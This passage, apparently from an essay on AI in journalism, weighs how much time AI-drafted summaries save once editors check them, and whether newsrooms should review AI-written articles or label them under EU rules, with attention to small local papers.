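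Whether AI still saves time depends on how much checking and rewriting the editor has to do. If a journalist needs 12 minutes to write a summary by hand, an AI draft that needs a four-minute comparison saves eight minutes. A draft that needs a ten-minute check saves two, and the average saving would fall to zero if one draft in six had to be rewritten from scratch. Long investigations may take longer with AI, because a reporter who gathers the facts herself verifies many of them along the way, while an editor who receives a finished AI draft has to start verifying from the beginning.

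These figures also hold only if editors stay attentive and resist automation bias. A newsroom could test this with planted errors, as a platform could, but it would need software to keep drafts containing those errors from being published if the editor approved them.

R Street warns that regulation will hurt small newsrooms most, because they have few staff and use AI to report on council meetings and public records that might otherwise get no coverage. It is objecting to the labelling requirement, but a strict duty of review would burden such newsrooms more. A local paper with two journalists could hardly check ten AI-written reports of council meetings a day and do anything else. Readers might still be better off with those reports than with none, provided they know nobody has checked them. The EU's label doesn't have to include that information, only that AI generated or altered the text.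 The newspaper could add "no editor has checked this article" at no expense, though some readers would justifiably trust it less.

A newsroom can choose between reviewing and labelling for each text. An editor who works alone and receives 60 summaries an hour could spend four minutes reviewing each of the 15 that concern health, crime or elections, and publish the other 45 with a label.
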